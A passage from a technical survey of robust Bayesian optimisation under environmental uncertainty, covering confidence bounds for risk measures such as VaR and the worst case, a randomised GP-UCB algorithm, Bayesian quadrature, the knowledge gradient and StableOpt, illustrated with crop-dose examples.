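Let $a$ be the width of the widest interval for $f$ at this design, which is $2\sqrt{\beta}\,\max_w \sigma(x, w)$. Then $u \le l + a$ in every environment, and so

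$$F[u] \le F[l + a] = F[l] + a.$$

The first step uses monotonicity and the second uses the shift property. In the example, $a$ is 7 and none of the five intervals is wider than 5.

Both properties are easy to check for each measure:

- **Expectation.** Each payoff enters with a probability that is never negative, so raising a payoff can't lower the sum. The probabilities add up to 1, so adding $c$ to every payoff adds $c$ to the sum.
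- **Worst case.** If $g \le h$ everywhere, then at the environment where $h$ is lowest, $g$ is at least as low, so the minimum of $g$ can't be above the minimum of $h$. Adding $c$ everywhere moves the minimum by $c$.
- **Best case.** The same argument applies at the environment where $g$ is highest.
- **VaR.** Raising payoffs can only reduce the probability that the payoff is at most $b$. Any $b$ that satisfies the VaR condition for $h$ therefore satisfies it for $g$, and the smallest such $b$ for $g$ is no higher. For the shift, $P(g + c \le b) = P(g \le b - c)$, so every qualifying $b$ moves up by $c$.

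CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to $\alpha$, so it also has both properties. Hurwicz's weighted mix of the worst and best cases has them too, because its weights add up to 1.

Inatsu and colleagues prove the width result separately for each measure, and their argument for VaR is essentially the one above. An algorithm can therefore learn any of these scores to a given accuracy by learning $f$ to that accuracy at one design, without building a model of $F$.

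### Scores without the two properties

A design's chance of reaching a fixed target is monotone but lacks the shift property. Suppose the target is 6 and a dose yields exactly 6 in all weather. Even if every interval has narrowed to between 5.99 and 6.01, every lower bound is below the target and every upper bound is above it, so the interval for the chance of success still runs from 0 to 1. Inatsu and colleagues point out this problem and give no width guarantee for the measure. Earlier methods avoided it by assuming that payoffs very close to the target are rare.

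The standard deviation of the payoff across environments, which designers may want to keep low, has neither property. Suppose $l$ is 0 and $u$ is 1 in every environment. Then the standard deviations $F[l]$ and $F[u]$ are both 0. But the true payoffs could be 0 in half the environments and 1 in the other half, which gives a true score of 0.5, outside the range from $F[l]$ to $F[u]$.

Inatsu and colleagues instead bound how far each payoff is from the mean. The deviation $f - \mathbb{E}[f]$ lies between $l - \mathbb{E}[u]$ and $u - \mathbb{E}[l]$, an interval of length at most $2a$. The smallest and largest absolute deviations in that interval, squared and averaged over $w$, give lower and upper bounds on the variance, and their square roots bound the standard deviation. They show that the resulting interval is no wider than

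$$\sqrt{8Ba + 5a^2},$$

where $B$ is an assumed limit on the size and roughness of $f$ (its norm in the function space that belongs to the kernel). For $B = 1$ and $a = 0.1$ this is 0.92, compared with 0.1 for the expectation. Narrowing the intervals for $f$ tenfold, to 0.01, reduces it only to 0.28.

The square root makes the standard deviation look much harder to learn than it is. It comes from one loose step in the proof, the inequality $\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q} \le \sqrt{p - q}$. Let $m(w)$ and $M(w)$ be the smallest and largest absolute deviations at $w$. They differ by at most the length of their interval, $2a$, so the triangle inequality gives

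$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[M^2]} - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[m^2]} \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(M - m)^2]} \le 2a.$$

The same interval is therefore at most 0.2 wide when $a = 0.1$. The standard deviation still needs its own formula, but the upper bound on its interval's width is only twice that for the expectation.

### The randomised algorithm

Inatsu builds an algorithm on these intervals that works for any of the measures. Let $N$ be the number of pairs $(x, w)$, for example 1,000 for 100 doses and 10 kinds of weather. Each round has six steps:

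1. Fit the Gaussian process for $f$ to all the results so far.
2. Draw a random number $\xi_t$ from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and set $\beta_t = 2\log N + \xi_t$.
3. Compute $l$ and $u$ for every pair with this $\beta_t$, and from them $F[l]$ and $F[u]$ for every design.
4. Choose $x_t$ by an upper-confidence-bound rule applied to $F$. The simplest such rule takes the design with the highest $F[u]$.
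5. Choose $w_t$ as the environment where the model's variance for $f(x_t, w)$ is greatest.
6. Test the pair $(x_t, w_t)$ and add the result to the data.

Only step 3 depends on the measure. Switching from the worst case to VaR changes one formula.

The chi-squared variable has a mean of 2, so with 1,000 pairs $\beta_t$ is never below 13.8 and averages 15.8. That makes $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ about 4 at every round, whereas under the schedule of Srinivas and colleagues it rises from 4.4 to 6.9 over 1,000 tests with the same number of inputs.

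The distribution in step 2 comes from picking the failure probability $\delta$ at random. With $\beta = 2\log(N/\delta)$, each interval misses $f$ with probability at most $e^{-\beta/2} = \delta/N$, so all $N$ intervals are correct with probability at least $1 - \delta$. A chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom has the same distribution as $-2\log U$, where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Step 2 therefore sets $\beta_t = 2\log(N/U)$, which is the same formula with $U$ in place of $\delta$.

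Inatsu took the idea of a random $\beta$ from ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Takeno, Inatsu and Karasuyama (2025), in *Regret Analysis for Randomized Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound*, draw $\beta$ from a shifted exponential distribution, and a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom is also exponential. They show that with a constant $\beta$ of similar size, the expected cumulative regret of GP-UCB can grow in proportion to the number of tests, in which case the average regret never goes to zero. A fixed $\beta$ can leave the search permanently stuck if the intervals happen to exclude the best input. Random draws have no upper limit, so the intervals are occasionally wide enough to bring that input back into consideration.

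### The regret bound

The randomised algorithm's guarantee holds on average over functions drawn from the Gaussian process, measurement errors and the draws of $\beta$. Its proof can't rely on every interval being correct at every round, the way the proof for GP-UCB does.

Consider one round, with the data so far held fixed. For any $\delta$, the best true score $F(x^*)$ is at most the highest upper bound with probability at least $1 - \delta$. In other words, the $(1-\delta)$-quantile of $F(x^*)$ is no higher than that bound. The mean of a random quantity is the average of its quantiles over all levels, so averaging over $\delta$ gives

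$$\mathbb{E}[F(x^*)] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\max_x F[u]\big].$$

The same reasoning shows that a design's expected score is at least as high as its average lower bound.

The two properties then limit how far apart these bounds can be. $F[u]$ is at most $\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\max_w\sigma(x,w)$ above the score of the posterior mean, and $F[l]$ is at most the same distance below it. If $x_t$ is the design with the highest upper bound, its expected regret is at most

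$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\sqrt{\beta_t} + \mathbb{E}\sqrt{\beta_t})\,\max_w \sigma_{t-1}(x_t, w)\big].$$

Step 5 is what makes this useful. The algorithm tests $x_t$ in exactly the environment where the standard deviation reaches that maximum, so a round with a large possible regret is also a round in which the model learns a lot. The information gain limits how often that can happen, as it does for GP-UCB, and the total comes to

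$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \sqrt{C\,T\,\mathbb{E}[\beta]\,\gamma_T},$$

where $C$ depends only on the noise and $\gamma_T$ is the maximum information gain over pairs $(x, w)$. Inatsu measures regret at the recommended design. If the algorithm recommends the design with the highest expected score under the model, that design's expected regret is no greater than the tested design's, and the bound covers both.

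Inatsu obtains the same bound for the expectation, the worst case, the best case, VaR and CVaR, because the derivation uses only the two properties of the measure, and all five measures have them.

### The bounding-box method

Two years earlier, Inatsu and colleagues had published a method that transfers bounds in the same way but uses a different $\beta$. Its purpose is to handle several objectives at once, such as the expected yield and the worst yield. Each design has an interval for each objective, and together the intervals form a box.

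With a single objective, the method tests the design with the highest upper bound, in the environment where the interval for $f$ is widest. It stops when the highest upper bound exceeds the highest lower bound by no more than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, and returns the design with the highest lower bound. If the intervals are correct, the best score is at most the highest upper bound and the returned design scores at least the highest lower bound, so its regret is at most $\varepsilon$.

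With several objectives, there is usually no single best design, so the method looks for the Pareto front, the trade-offs that no design can improve on in every objective. It keeps a set of recommended designs based on their lower bounds, and tests the design whose upper bounds go furthest beyond that set. Suppose two recommended designs have lower bounds of (5, 3) and (4, 4) for the expected and worst yields, and a candidate has upper bounds of (5.5, 5). The candidate could beat the first design by up to 2 in worst yield and the second by up to 1.5 in expected yield. Its priority is the smaller of these, 1.5. The search stops when no design has a priority above $\varepsilon$.

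The stopping rule is the method's main practical advantage because regret cannot be observed during a search. It also works with approximate calculations. Inatsu and colleagues prove that if the program computes the lower and upper bounds with small errors and finds only a nearly optimal $x$ to test, the three errors are added to $\varepsilon$.

The method treats $f$ as a fixed function whose norm is at most $B$, and its $\beta$ is deterministic. For one objective,

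$$\sqrt{\beta_t} = B + \sqrt{2\big(\gamma_t + \log(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

With $B = 1$, an information gain of 10 and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 6.0. The user has to supply $B$, which is rarely known. $\beta$ also grows with the information gain, so the intervals become more conservative as the search goes on. Inatsu and colleagues mentioned the randomised $\beta$ as a possible improvement, but were unsure whether it would carry over, because its theory assumed a single objective and a function drawn from a Gaussian process, and the 2025 algorithm keeps both assumptions.

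| | Bounding-box method (2023) | Randomised algorithm (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | One or several | One |
| $\beta$ | Fixed formula, grows with information gain | Random, same distribution every round if the inputs are finite |
| Assumption about $f$ | Fixed function with norm at most $B$ | Draw from the Gaussian process |
| Guarantee | Accuracy $\varepsilon$ on stopping, with probability $1 - \delta$ | Regret on average |

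The difference in $\beta$ has a large effect on the guarantees for rough functions. Modellers often describe these functions with a Matérn kernel, whose parameter $\nu$ sets the smoothness. For this kernel, *On Improved Regret Bounds In Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Noise* (2024) gives a maximum information gain $\gamma_T$ of order $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. With $\nu = 5/2$ and four dimensions (a dose plus temperature, light and water), the information gain grows like $T^{4/9}$. The randomised bound on average regret is proportional to $\sqrt{\gamma_T/T}$, so halving it takes about 12 times as many tests. In the bounding-box guarantee, $\beta$ contributes a second factor of $\gamma_T$, so the error bound shrinks only like $\gamma_T/\sqrt{T}$, or $T^{-1/18}$. Halving this bound takes about 260,000 times as many tests, and with a fifth dimension it no longer shrinks.

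### What an identical bound leaves open

Two problems with the same upper bound on regret can have very different actual regret, so the bound does not show that the five measures are equally hard to optimise.

The bound is also high. With the noise variance of 0.25 used earlier, 1,000 pairs and an information gain of 10, it is about 2.8 for average regret after 100 tests, when the prior standard deviation of $f$ is 1. Getting the bound below 0.5 takes about 3,100 tests, far more than most growers could run.

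Part of the excess comes from the proofs. Iwazaki lowered the bound for ordinary GP-UCB without changing the algorithm. *Regret-Based $(\epsilon,\delta)$-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tightens the bound at each round by adding to the analysis four parameters that don't affect which tests are chosen. A better proof might also give the five measures separate bounds, since the current proof replaces each measure's interval with the widest interval for $f$.

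The rule for choosing $w$ is wasteful for the same reason. In the dose example with three kinds of weather, the model's variance is greatest in $w_1$, so the algorithm would test there. But $w_1$ has a probability of only 0.05, and the VaR interval at level 0.1 is 4 to 6 whatever the yield in $w_1$. A test in $w_1$ could help only through what it implies about the yield in the other two kinds of weather. Other rules for choosing $w$ suit the worst case or VaR better, but the bound does not reflect this advantage.

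The bound does not include computing time either. With 10 kinds of weather, each score is quick to calculate. When the weather varies continuously, the worst and best cases require a search over $w$ for every design under consideration, and VaR requires estimating a whole distribution.

A grower planning one search may care less about average regret than about the chance of a bad result. Inatsu also gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. It is the bound on average regret divided by $\delta$, which follows from Markov's inequality because regret can't be negative. At 95% confidence, this makes the bound 20 times as high. In the bound of Srinivas and colleagues, by contrast, $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm.

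All of these guarantees also depend on the model being right. Margraf and colleagues state that the average regret of CV-UCB, an existing algorithm for CVaR, goes to zero if the Gaussian process is well specified. In practice the designer estimates the kernel's length scales from the same few tests. A poor estimate makes the intervals for $f$ wrong, and the scores are computed from those intervals.

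### Scoring a design on the posterior mean

At the end of the search, the grower has to choose a dose. An easy method is to treat the posterior mean $\mu$ as the true function and pick the dose with the highest $F[\mu]$. For most measures, this differs from picking the dose with the highest expected score, $\mathbb{E}[F[f]]$, averaged over the model's uncertainty about $f$.

For the worst case, $F[\mu]$ is too high. The minimum of $f$ over all weather is at most $f(x, w)$ for any particular $w$. Averaging over the model's uncertainty, the expected minimum is at most $\mu(x, w)$. This is true for every $w$, including the one where $\mu$ is lowest, so

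$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_w f(x,w)\big] \le \min_w \mu(x,w).$$

Suppose a dose yields 6 in wet seasons, while its dry-season yield is uncertain, with mean 6 and standard deviation 2. The worst case of the posterior mean, $F[\mu]$, is 6, but the expected worst case is 5.2, because the dry yield is below 6 half the time and the minimum can never rise above 6. A well-tested dose that yields 5.5 in all weather therefore has the higher expected worst case, even though its $F[\mu]$ is lower.

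For the best case, the inequality is reversed, and $F[\mu]$ is too low. The expected best case of the uncertain dose is 6.8. The errors grow with the number of environments. With 20 unrelated environments that have the same mean and standard deviation, the expected minimum is about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, and the expected maximum is as far above it.

The expectation has no such error. Averaging over models and then over weather gives the same result as averaging in the opposite order, so $F[\mu] = \mathbb{E}[F[f]]$, as Inatsu proves.

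Computing VaR from the posterior mean can underestimate or overestimate its expected value, even at a cautious level. With 20 equally likely seasons and $\alpha = 0.1$, VaR is the second-lowest yield. Suppose the two driest seasons have yields far below the rest, one known to be 0 and the other with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second-lowest yield is then the higher of these two, with an expected value of 0.4, while the posterior mean gives 0. If instead one season is certain to have the lowest yield and the next two lowest are the pair just described, the second-lowest yield is the lower of that pair. Its expected value is −0.4, and the posterior mean again gives 0.

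The same two properties bound the error by the expected size of the largest gap between $f$ and $\mu$ at that design, so the error shrinks as tests accumulate. While it is still large, the grower can estimate $\mathbb{E}[F[f]]$ by drawing many functions from the model, scoring the dose on each one and averaging the scores.

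## Why is the expectation the easiest objective to optimise, and what does it hide?

The expectation is the only one of the four objectives that follows a Gaussian process whenever $f$ does. The designer can therefore compute its mean and variance directly, and acquisition functions from ordinary Bayesian optimisation work on $F$ with little change.

### The posterior of an average

A weighted sum of jointly normal yields is normal, and so is an integral, which is a limit of such sums. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expensive Integrands*, give the formulas for weather with density $p(w)$:

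$$\mathbb{E}[F(x)] = \int \mu_t(x,w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

$$\text{Cov}\big(F(x),F(x')\big) = \iint C_t\big((x,w),(x',w')\big)\,p(w)\,p(w')\,dw\,dw'$$

Here $C_t$ is the model's posterior covariance between two values of $f$, and setting $x' = x$ gives the variance of $F(x)$. This technique is called Bayesian quadrature ("quadrature" is an old word for numerical integration). According to Mahsereci and Karvonen's survey *Bayesian Quadrature* (2026), Persi Diaconis and Anthony O'Hagan popularised it in the late 1980s.

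The double integral allows for errors that cancel, while the interval from $F[l]$ to $F[u]$ does not. If two kinds of weather are equally likely, each yield has a standard deviation of 1, and the two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then the variance of the average yield is $(1+\rho)/2$.

### A worked example

Take one dose and let $w$ be temperature, normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. With the squared exponential kernel, the covariance between the average yield and the yield at a particular temperature $w'$ is

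$$\int e^{-(w-w')^2/2\ell^2}\,p(w)\,dw = \frac{\ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2+s^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(w'-m)^2}{2(\ell^2+s^2)}\right).$$

The formula holds because the kernel is a normal density multiplied by $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\ell$, and integrating the product of two normal densities adds their variances. Integrating again over $w'$ gives the prior variance of the average, $\ell/\sqrt{\ell^2+2s^2}$.

Suppose field temperatures have mean 20 degrees and standard deviation 3, and the length scale is 4 degrees. Then $\sqrt{\ell^2+s^2} = 5$, and the covariance is $0.8$ at 20 degrees. The prior variance of the average is $4/\sqrt{34} = 0.686$, less than the prior variance of 1 at any single temperature. With a noise variance of 0.25, one test has the following effect:

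| Temperature of the test | Covariance with the average | Variance of the average afterwards | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | | 0.686 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.174 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.49 | 0.498 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.677 | 0.82 |

A single test at 20 degrees removes 75% of the variance, because the yield there is a good guide to the yield at most temperatures the field will have. A result of +1 raises the estimated average to 0.64, while the same result at 30 degrees would raise it to only 0.09.

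A second test is more useful at a different temperature. Two tests at 20 degrees leave a variance of 0.117, while one at 18 and one at 22 leave 0.098.

All of this depends on how smoothly the yield varies with temperature. If the length scale were 1 degree instead of 4, a test at 20 degrees would remove only 35% of the variance of the average.

### When the integrals have no formula

*A Dictionary of Closed-Form Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Briol, Gessner and colleagues, 2025) collects the known formulas for averaged kernels. The squared exponential kernel has them for both normal and uniform $w$. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$ and one normally distributed $w$, the dictionary lists a formula for the single integral but none for the double one, so the designer can compute the mean of $F$ exactly but has to approximate its variance.

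The simplest approximation replaces $p(w)$ with a finite set of weighted weather conditions, which turns the integrals into sums. Beland and Nair (2017), in *Bayesian Optimization Under Uncertainty*, suggest sparse quadrature, which evaluates the integrand on a thinned-out grid. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier prefer to change the variable. For example, if rainfall has a skewed distribution, the designer can replace each amount of rain with the value at the same quantile of a normal distribution and model $f$ as a function of that value. None of these methods requires extra trials, because the integrals involve only the kernel and the distribution of $w$.

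### Many environmental variables

With a squared exponential kernel and independent normal variables, the averaged kernel is a product of one-dimensional terms, so it is quick to compute in any number of dimensions. Learning $f$ is harder, especially with many variables. If every variable has the same ratio of length scale to standard deviation as temperature in the example, a test at the mean conditions removes 75% of the variance of the average with one variable, 65% with three and 40% with ten. A variable with little effect on yield has a long length scale, and its term is close to 1, so adding it barely changes the percentage removed.

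Computation also becomes a problem when the integrals need a grid. With five values per variable, the grid has 125 points for three variables and almost 10 million for ten. Mahsereci and Karvonen point to sparse grids and lattices as alternatives.

The convergence rates show the same decline. For a Matérn kernel and exact test results, *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) gives a bound on the worst-case error of the average that shrinks like $n^{-1/2-\nu/d}$, where $n$ is the number of tests at one design and $d$ the number of environmental variables. With $\nu = 5/2$, ten times as many tests divide the bound by 1,000 for one variable, by about 22 for three and by 5.6 for ten. Averaging random trials without a model divides the typical error by 3.2 for the same increase in tests, in any dimension. Measurement noise also limits the long-run gain to 3.2, so the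 faster rates matter mostly for simulators with little or no noise.

### Choosing the design first

The design of a hip implant motivated *Sequential Design of Computer Experiments to Minimize Integrated Response Functions* (Williams, Santner and Notz, 2000). The design variables described the implant's geometry, and the environmental variables described the patient's bones and activity. One simulation took five to ten hours, so averaging over 12 kinds of patient could take five days for a single design.

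Their method chooses $x$ by expected improvement, the average amount by which a design's $F$ would beat the best $F$ among the designs tested so far. It then chooses the $w$ that would most reduce the expected squared error in the estimate of $F$ at that $x$. They tried it on two artificial functions:

- **Product of two Branin functions, with 12 environments.** After 40 initial tests, the method needed 19 more to find the maximum. Finding the minimum took 116 more and ended within 1.15% of the true value, because the function is flat there and has two other low points.
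- **Hartman function, with 49 environments.** The method came within 1% of the minimum after 82 tests in total. Computing the average directly would have used up those tests before finishing a second design.

Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier identify a flaw in this rule. Suppose there are finitely many designs and the search has tested each one once, in one kind of weather. Every design has now been tested, so none can beat the best tested design. Expected improvement is therefore zero everywhere, even though every design's average may still be uncertain, and a poor tie-breaking rule could select the same design forever.

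Beland and Nair also choose $x$ first, but let the user pick the acquisition function. On a Branin function with uniform errors of up to 1 in each input, they ran each acquisition function 25 times from 10 random starting points. Probability of improvement did consistently well, while expected improvement explored more at first and needed more tests. Without input errors, the function has three equally good minima, but averaging over the errors leaves only one of them as the best.

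### Choosing the design and the environment together

Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier base their method on the knowledge gradient, which values a test by how much it should improve the final choice. Expected improvement assumes that the designer will return a design already tested. As *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) explains, the knowledge gradient drops this assumption and allows any design whose estimated score is high enough. For an averaged objective, each round works as follows:

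1. Compute the posterior mean $a(x')$ of $F(x')$ for every design $x'$. If testing stopped now, the designer would choose the highest, with expected score $\max a(x')$.
2. Take a candidate pair $(x, w)$. Its result would change all the posterior means together, to $a(x') + \tilde\sigma(x')Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\tilde\sigma(x')$ is the covariance between $F(x')$ and the result, divided by the standard deviation of the result.
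3. Compute the value of the test, $V(x,w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{x'}\{a(x') + \tilde\sigma(x')Z\}\big] - \max_{x'} a(x')$.
4. Test the pair with the highest value and update the model.

When the budget runs out, the designer takes the design with the highest posterior mean.

Suppose the grower knows that one dose averages 0.5. A second, unrelated dose is the untested one from the temperature example, with an estimated average of 0. Testing the first dose again has no value. Testing the second at 20 degrees gives $\tilde\sigma = 0.8/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.72$. The grower would switch only if the new estimate exceeded 0.5, and averaging the gain over all possible results gives a value of 0.10. The value falls to 0.03 at 25 degrees and almost zero at 30 degrees, where almost no plausible result would change the decision.

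A rule that chooses $x$ first can miss differences in how much one trial reveals about the average. A promising dose may depend on so many conditions that one trial reveals little about its average, while one trial of a slightly less promising dose could be enough to estimate its average well.

The rule is optimal if only one test remains, and a heuristic otherwise. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier prove that it finds the best design in the long run when $\Omega$ is finite. The rule is slow to compute because evaluating each candidate requires a search over all designs. *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) offers a faster calculation for the ordinary problem without $w$.

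### The experiments

Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier ran seven comparisons. The "standard" methods are expected improvement and the ordinary knowledge gradient, which model $F$ directly and ignore $w$. The "multi-task" method, by Swersky and colleagues, models $f(x,w)$ but chooses $x$ before $w$.

| Problem | Environmental variable | Runs of the new method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | One normal variable | 3,000 | Well ahead of both standard methods |
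| Product of Branin functions | 12 combinations | 100 | Well ahead of multi-task and of Williams and colleagues |
| New York bike sharing | Total demand in a morning | 300 | Found a good allocation quickly, while multi-task did poorly |
| Recommender system | 5 parts of the data | 35 | Level with multi-task, ahead of expected improvement |
| Image classifier | 5 parts of the data | 90 | Level with multi-task, ahead of expected improvement |
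| Shop inventory | Two summaries of customers' tastes | 100 | Ahead of multi-task and expected improvement |
| Random functions | 50 values | 500 per function | From under 50% worse to about 10 times better than the ordinary knowledge gradient |

In the bike-sharing problem, the designer distributes 6,000 bikes among four groups of stations before the rush hour. The aim is to minimise the expected number of trips on which the rider finds no bike or no free dock.

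Much of the gain comes from accounting for $w$ in the payoff $zx^2 + w$, where $z$ and $w$ are random with variance 1 and $x$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A method that ignores $w$ faces noise with a variance of at least 1. Including $w$ in the model reduces that variance to at most 0.0625.

On the random functions, the new method did best when the length scale was between about 6% and 16% of the range of the inputs. If $f$ barely changes with $w$, modelling $w$ helps little, and if $f$ changes very fast, a test at one $w$ gives no information about the others. The two ties came from problems with only five environments that closely resembled one another. Anyone with a handful of similar environments can therefore probably use the simpler multi-task method.

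### Uncertainty about the average is not risk

The variance of $F(x)$ measures uncertainty about the average yield, which has a standard deviation of 0.42 after one test at 20 degrees. It doesn't measure how much the yield varies from season to season. A dose that always yields 5 and a dose that yields 0 or 10 with equal probability end up with the same posterior for $F$.

The designer can still recover the missing information from the model of $f$ by computing a quantile or a minimum for the chosen dose. But a search for the best average tests mostly in typical weather, so the model's estimate of the average becomes accurate well before its estimates in the tails. In the example, the test at 20 degrees halves the standard deviation of the average, but it lowers the standard deviation of the yield at 26 degrees, two standard deviations above the mean temperature, only from 1 to 0.96.

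### Repeated use

The main argument for the expectation is that good and bad results even out over many uses. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier interpret $p(w)$ as the fraction of time that condition $w$ occurs, and give the examples of an aircraft wing and ride-sharing dispatch software.

Designs A and C from the earlier table show how quickly this happens. A always earns 5, while C earns 3 with probability 0.2 and 8 otherwise. In a single season, C has a 20% chance of earning less than A. Over five independent seasons, the chance that C's total is lower than A's is 0.7%, and over 20 seasons it is about 1 in 66,000.

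Independence is essential here. If the environment is a permanent feature of the field, such as a soil type the grower cannot identify, the chance stays at 20% however long the grower farms. The hip implant combines both situations. A manufacturer that sells thousands of implants will see results close to the average over patients, but each patient gets only one result, which depends on their own bones. The average is the right target for the manufacturer's statistics, but it may hide a group of patients for whom the implant works badly.

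Repetition makes irreversible failures more likely. Over 20 seasons, design B has a higher expected total than A, 114 against 100. But if B's loss of 10, which has a probability of 0.05 each season, bankrupts the farm, the chance of bankruptcy within 20 seasons is 64% and B's expected total falls to 73. Ranking B above A is then a mistake, caused by the choice of payoff rather than by averaging. If $f$ were the total over all 20 seasons, including those lost to bankruptcy, its expectation would correctly rank A above B.

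Compounding gains cause a similar problem. A dose that multiplies the grower's capital by 1.5 in half of all seasons and by 0.6 in the other half has an average multiplier of 1.05, but one good and one bad season together leave only 90% of the original capital. For long-run growth, the grower should maximise the average logarithm of the multiplier.

If a design will be used only once, long-run performance is not a reason to maximise its average payoff. Cakmak and colleagues consider average performance the wrong target in many high-stakes settings, and note that regulators require banks to use value-at-risk. Williams and colleagues had already noted in 2000 that a quantile or the variance may matter more than the mean in practice.

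### Averaging a utility instead

An expectation can still express caution if the designer averages a utility of the payoff instead of the payoff itself. The designer chooses an increasing function $U$ that rises more slowly at higher payoffs, so that losses count for more than equal gains, and maximises $\mathbb{E}_w[U(f(x,w))]$. Under classical expected-utility theory, the designer should do this even for a decision made once.

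One common choice is $U(y) = -e^{-y/c}$, where a smaller $c$ means more caution. The table converts each design's average utility back into a certain payoff with the same utility:

| | Expectation | Utility, $c = 5$ | Utility, $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5.0** |
| B | 5.7 | 2.3 | −7.0 |
| C | **7.0** | **6.5** | 4.6 |
| D | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Even mild caution moves B from second place to last, and strong caution puts A first. The reply therefore works in principle, but it loses most of the properties that made the expectation easy to optimise.

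If $f$ follows a Gaussian process, $U(f)$ generally does not. Mahsereci and Karvonen explain that the integral keeps its exact normal posterior when $U$ only shifts and rescales $f$. For other transformations, there is no general formula for the posterior, and practitioners usually use a normal approximation. The simple update in step 2 of the knowledge gradient also fails in these cases, so the designer has to estimate the value of a test by simulation, as Cakmak and colleagues do for VaR and CVaR.

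Scoring a dose by its posterior mean no longer works either. Under the exponential utility, a yield with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is worth $\mu - \sigma^2/(2c)$. If the posterior mean is 6, the standard deviation is 2 and $c = 5$, the yield is worth 5.6 rather than 6.

Another option is to convert each test result to a utility and fit the Gaussian process to those values. Beland and Nair propose this for the average of the squared payoff. The average is then exactly normal again under the model, but measurement noise causes bias. With $c = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.25, the exponential makes measured utilities 13% worse on average than the true ones. The transformed function can also be much harder to model. With $c = 1$, B has a utility of about −22,000 in its worst environment and almost exactly zero in the other four, and a standard kernel fits such a sharp change badly.

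Using expected utility also requires choosing $U$. The ranking of A and C reverses when $c$ is about 1.3, and few growers could say whether their own $c$ is higher or lower than that. Cakmak and colleagues consider risk measures often easier to interpret than expected utility. For example, a grower may not know what $c$ should be but still know that a one-in-ten chance of a ruinous season is too high.

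## How is the worst case optimised, and when is it too cautious?

A designer who optimises the worst case looks for the design with the highest guaranteed payoff:

$$\max_{x} \min_{w \in \Omega} f(x,w).$$

Kudva and Paulson (2025), in *BONSAI*, interpret this "max-min" problem as a two-player game. The designer first chooses $x$, then an opponent who has seen $x$ picks the most damaging $w$. Weather does not respond to the grower's choice, so here the imagined opponent is only a way of being careful. In other problems, good performance in the worst case is an actual requirement. Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, give the example of tuning an algorithm that has to work on several types of data. The algorithm will be used on every type, so its lowest result matters even if that type of data is rare.

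### How StableOpt chooses a test

For an unknown $f$ and noisy tests, Bogunovic and colleagues propose an algorithm called StableOpt. It is still in use: *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) presents its rule as a way to find recipes that tolerate implementation errors and variable raw materials. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the confidence bounds $l$ and $u$ for every pair $(x, w)$.
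2. Find each design's lowest upper bound over $w$, and choose the design $x_t$ for which this is highest.
3. For that design, choose the environment $w_t$ with the lowest lower bound.
4. Test the pair $(x_t, w_t)$ and update the model.

At the end, the algorithm recommends the design whose lowest lower bound was highest, out of those it chose in step 2.

Here are two invented doses, with the model's interval for the yield in each kind of weather:

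| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | Lowest upper bound | Lowest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose P | 4 to 5 | 6 to 9 | 3 to 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Dose Q | 3 to 8 | 8 to 15 | 5 to 7 | 7 | 3 |

P's worst yield can't be above 5, while Q's could be as high as 7, so StableOpt chooses Q. It then tests Q in $w_1$, where the yield could be as low as 3. GP-UCB would test Q in $w_2$, the most favourable weather. Inatsu's rule would also test Q in $w_2$, because the interval there is the widest. But Q yields at least 8 in $w_2$ and at most 7 in $w_3$, so $w_2$ can't be Q's worst weather.

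### Optimistic about f, pessimistic about w

Step 2 is optimistic in the same way as GP-UCB. It gives each design the best worst case that the data allow, so the algorithm doesn't rule out a good design for lack of tests. Step 3 is pessimistic because the designer needs to know which weather could do the most damage.

If step 3 used upper bounds as well, the algorithm would test Q in $w_3$, where Q's upper bound is lowest. If the true yield there is 6, repeated tests would narrow the interval around 6. Q would still look better than P, and $w_3$ would still have Q's lowest upper bound, so the algorithm would keep testing Q in $w_3$. It might never test Q in $w_1$, where the yield is only 3.

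The regret proof uses both choices. If all the intervals are correct, the best worst case is at most the highest of the lowest upper bounds, which belongs to $x_t$. The worst case of $x_t$ is at least its lowest lower bound, $l(x_t, w_t)$. So the regret of $x_t$ is at most

$$\min_w u(x_t, w) - l(x_t, w_t) \;\le\; u(x_t, w_t) - l(x_t, w_t) = 2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t, w_t).$$

For dose Q, the left-hand side is $7 - 3 = 4$ and the right-hand side is $8 - 3 = 5$. As with GP-UCB, the information gain then limits the total regret.

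Bogunovic and colleagues originally wrote the algorithm for designs that an adversary can shift by up to a distance $\varepsilon$. The version for environmental variables is a special case that treats $(x, w)$ as a single input, measures distance by $x$ alone, and sets $\varepsilon = 0$. The adversary then can't move $x$ but can move $w$ anywhere in $\Omega$.

### How many tests it needs

With probability at least $1-\xi$, the recommended design's regret is at most $\eta$ once the number of tests satisfies

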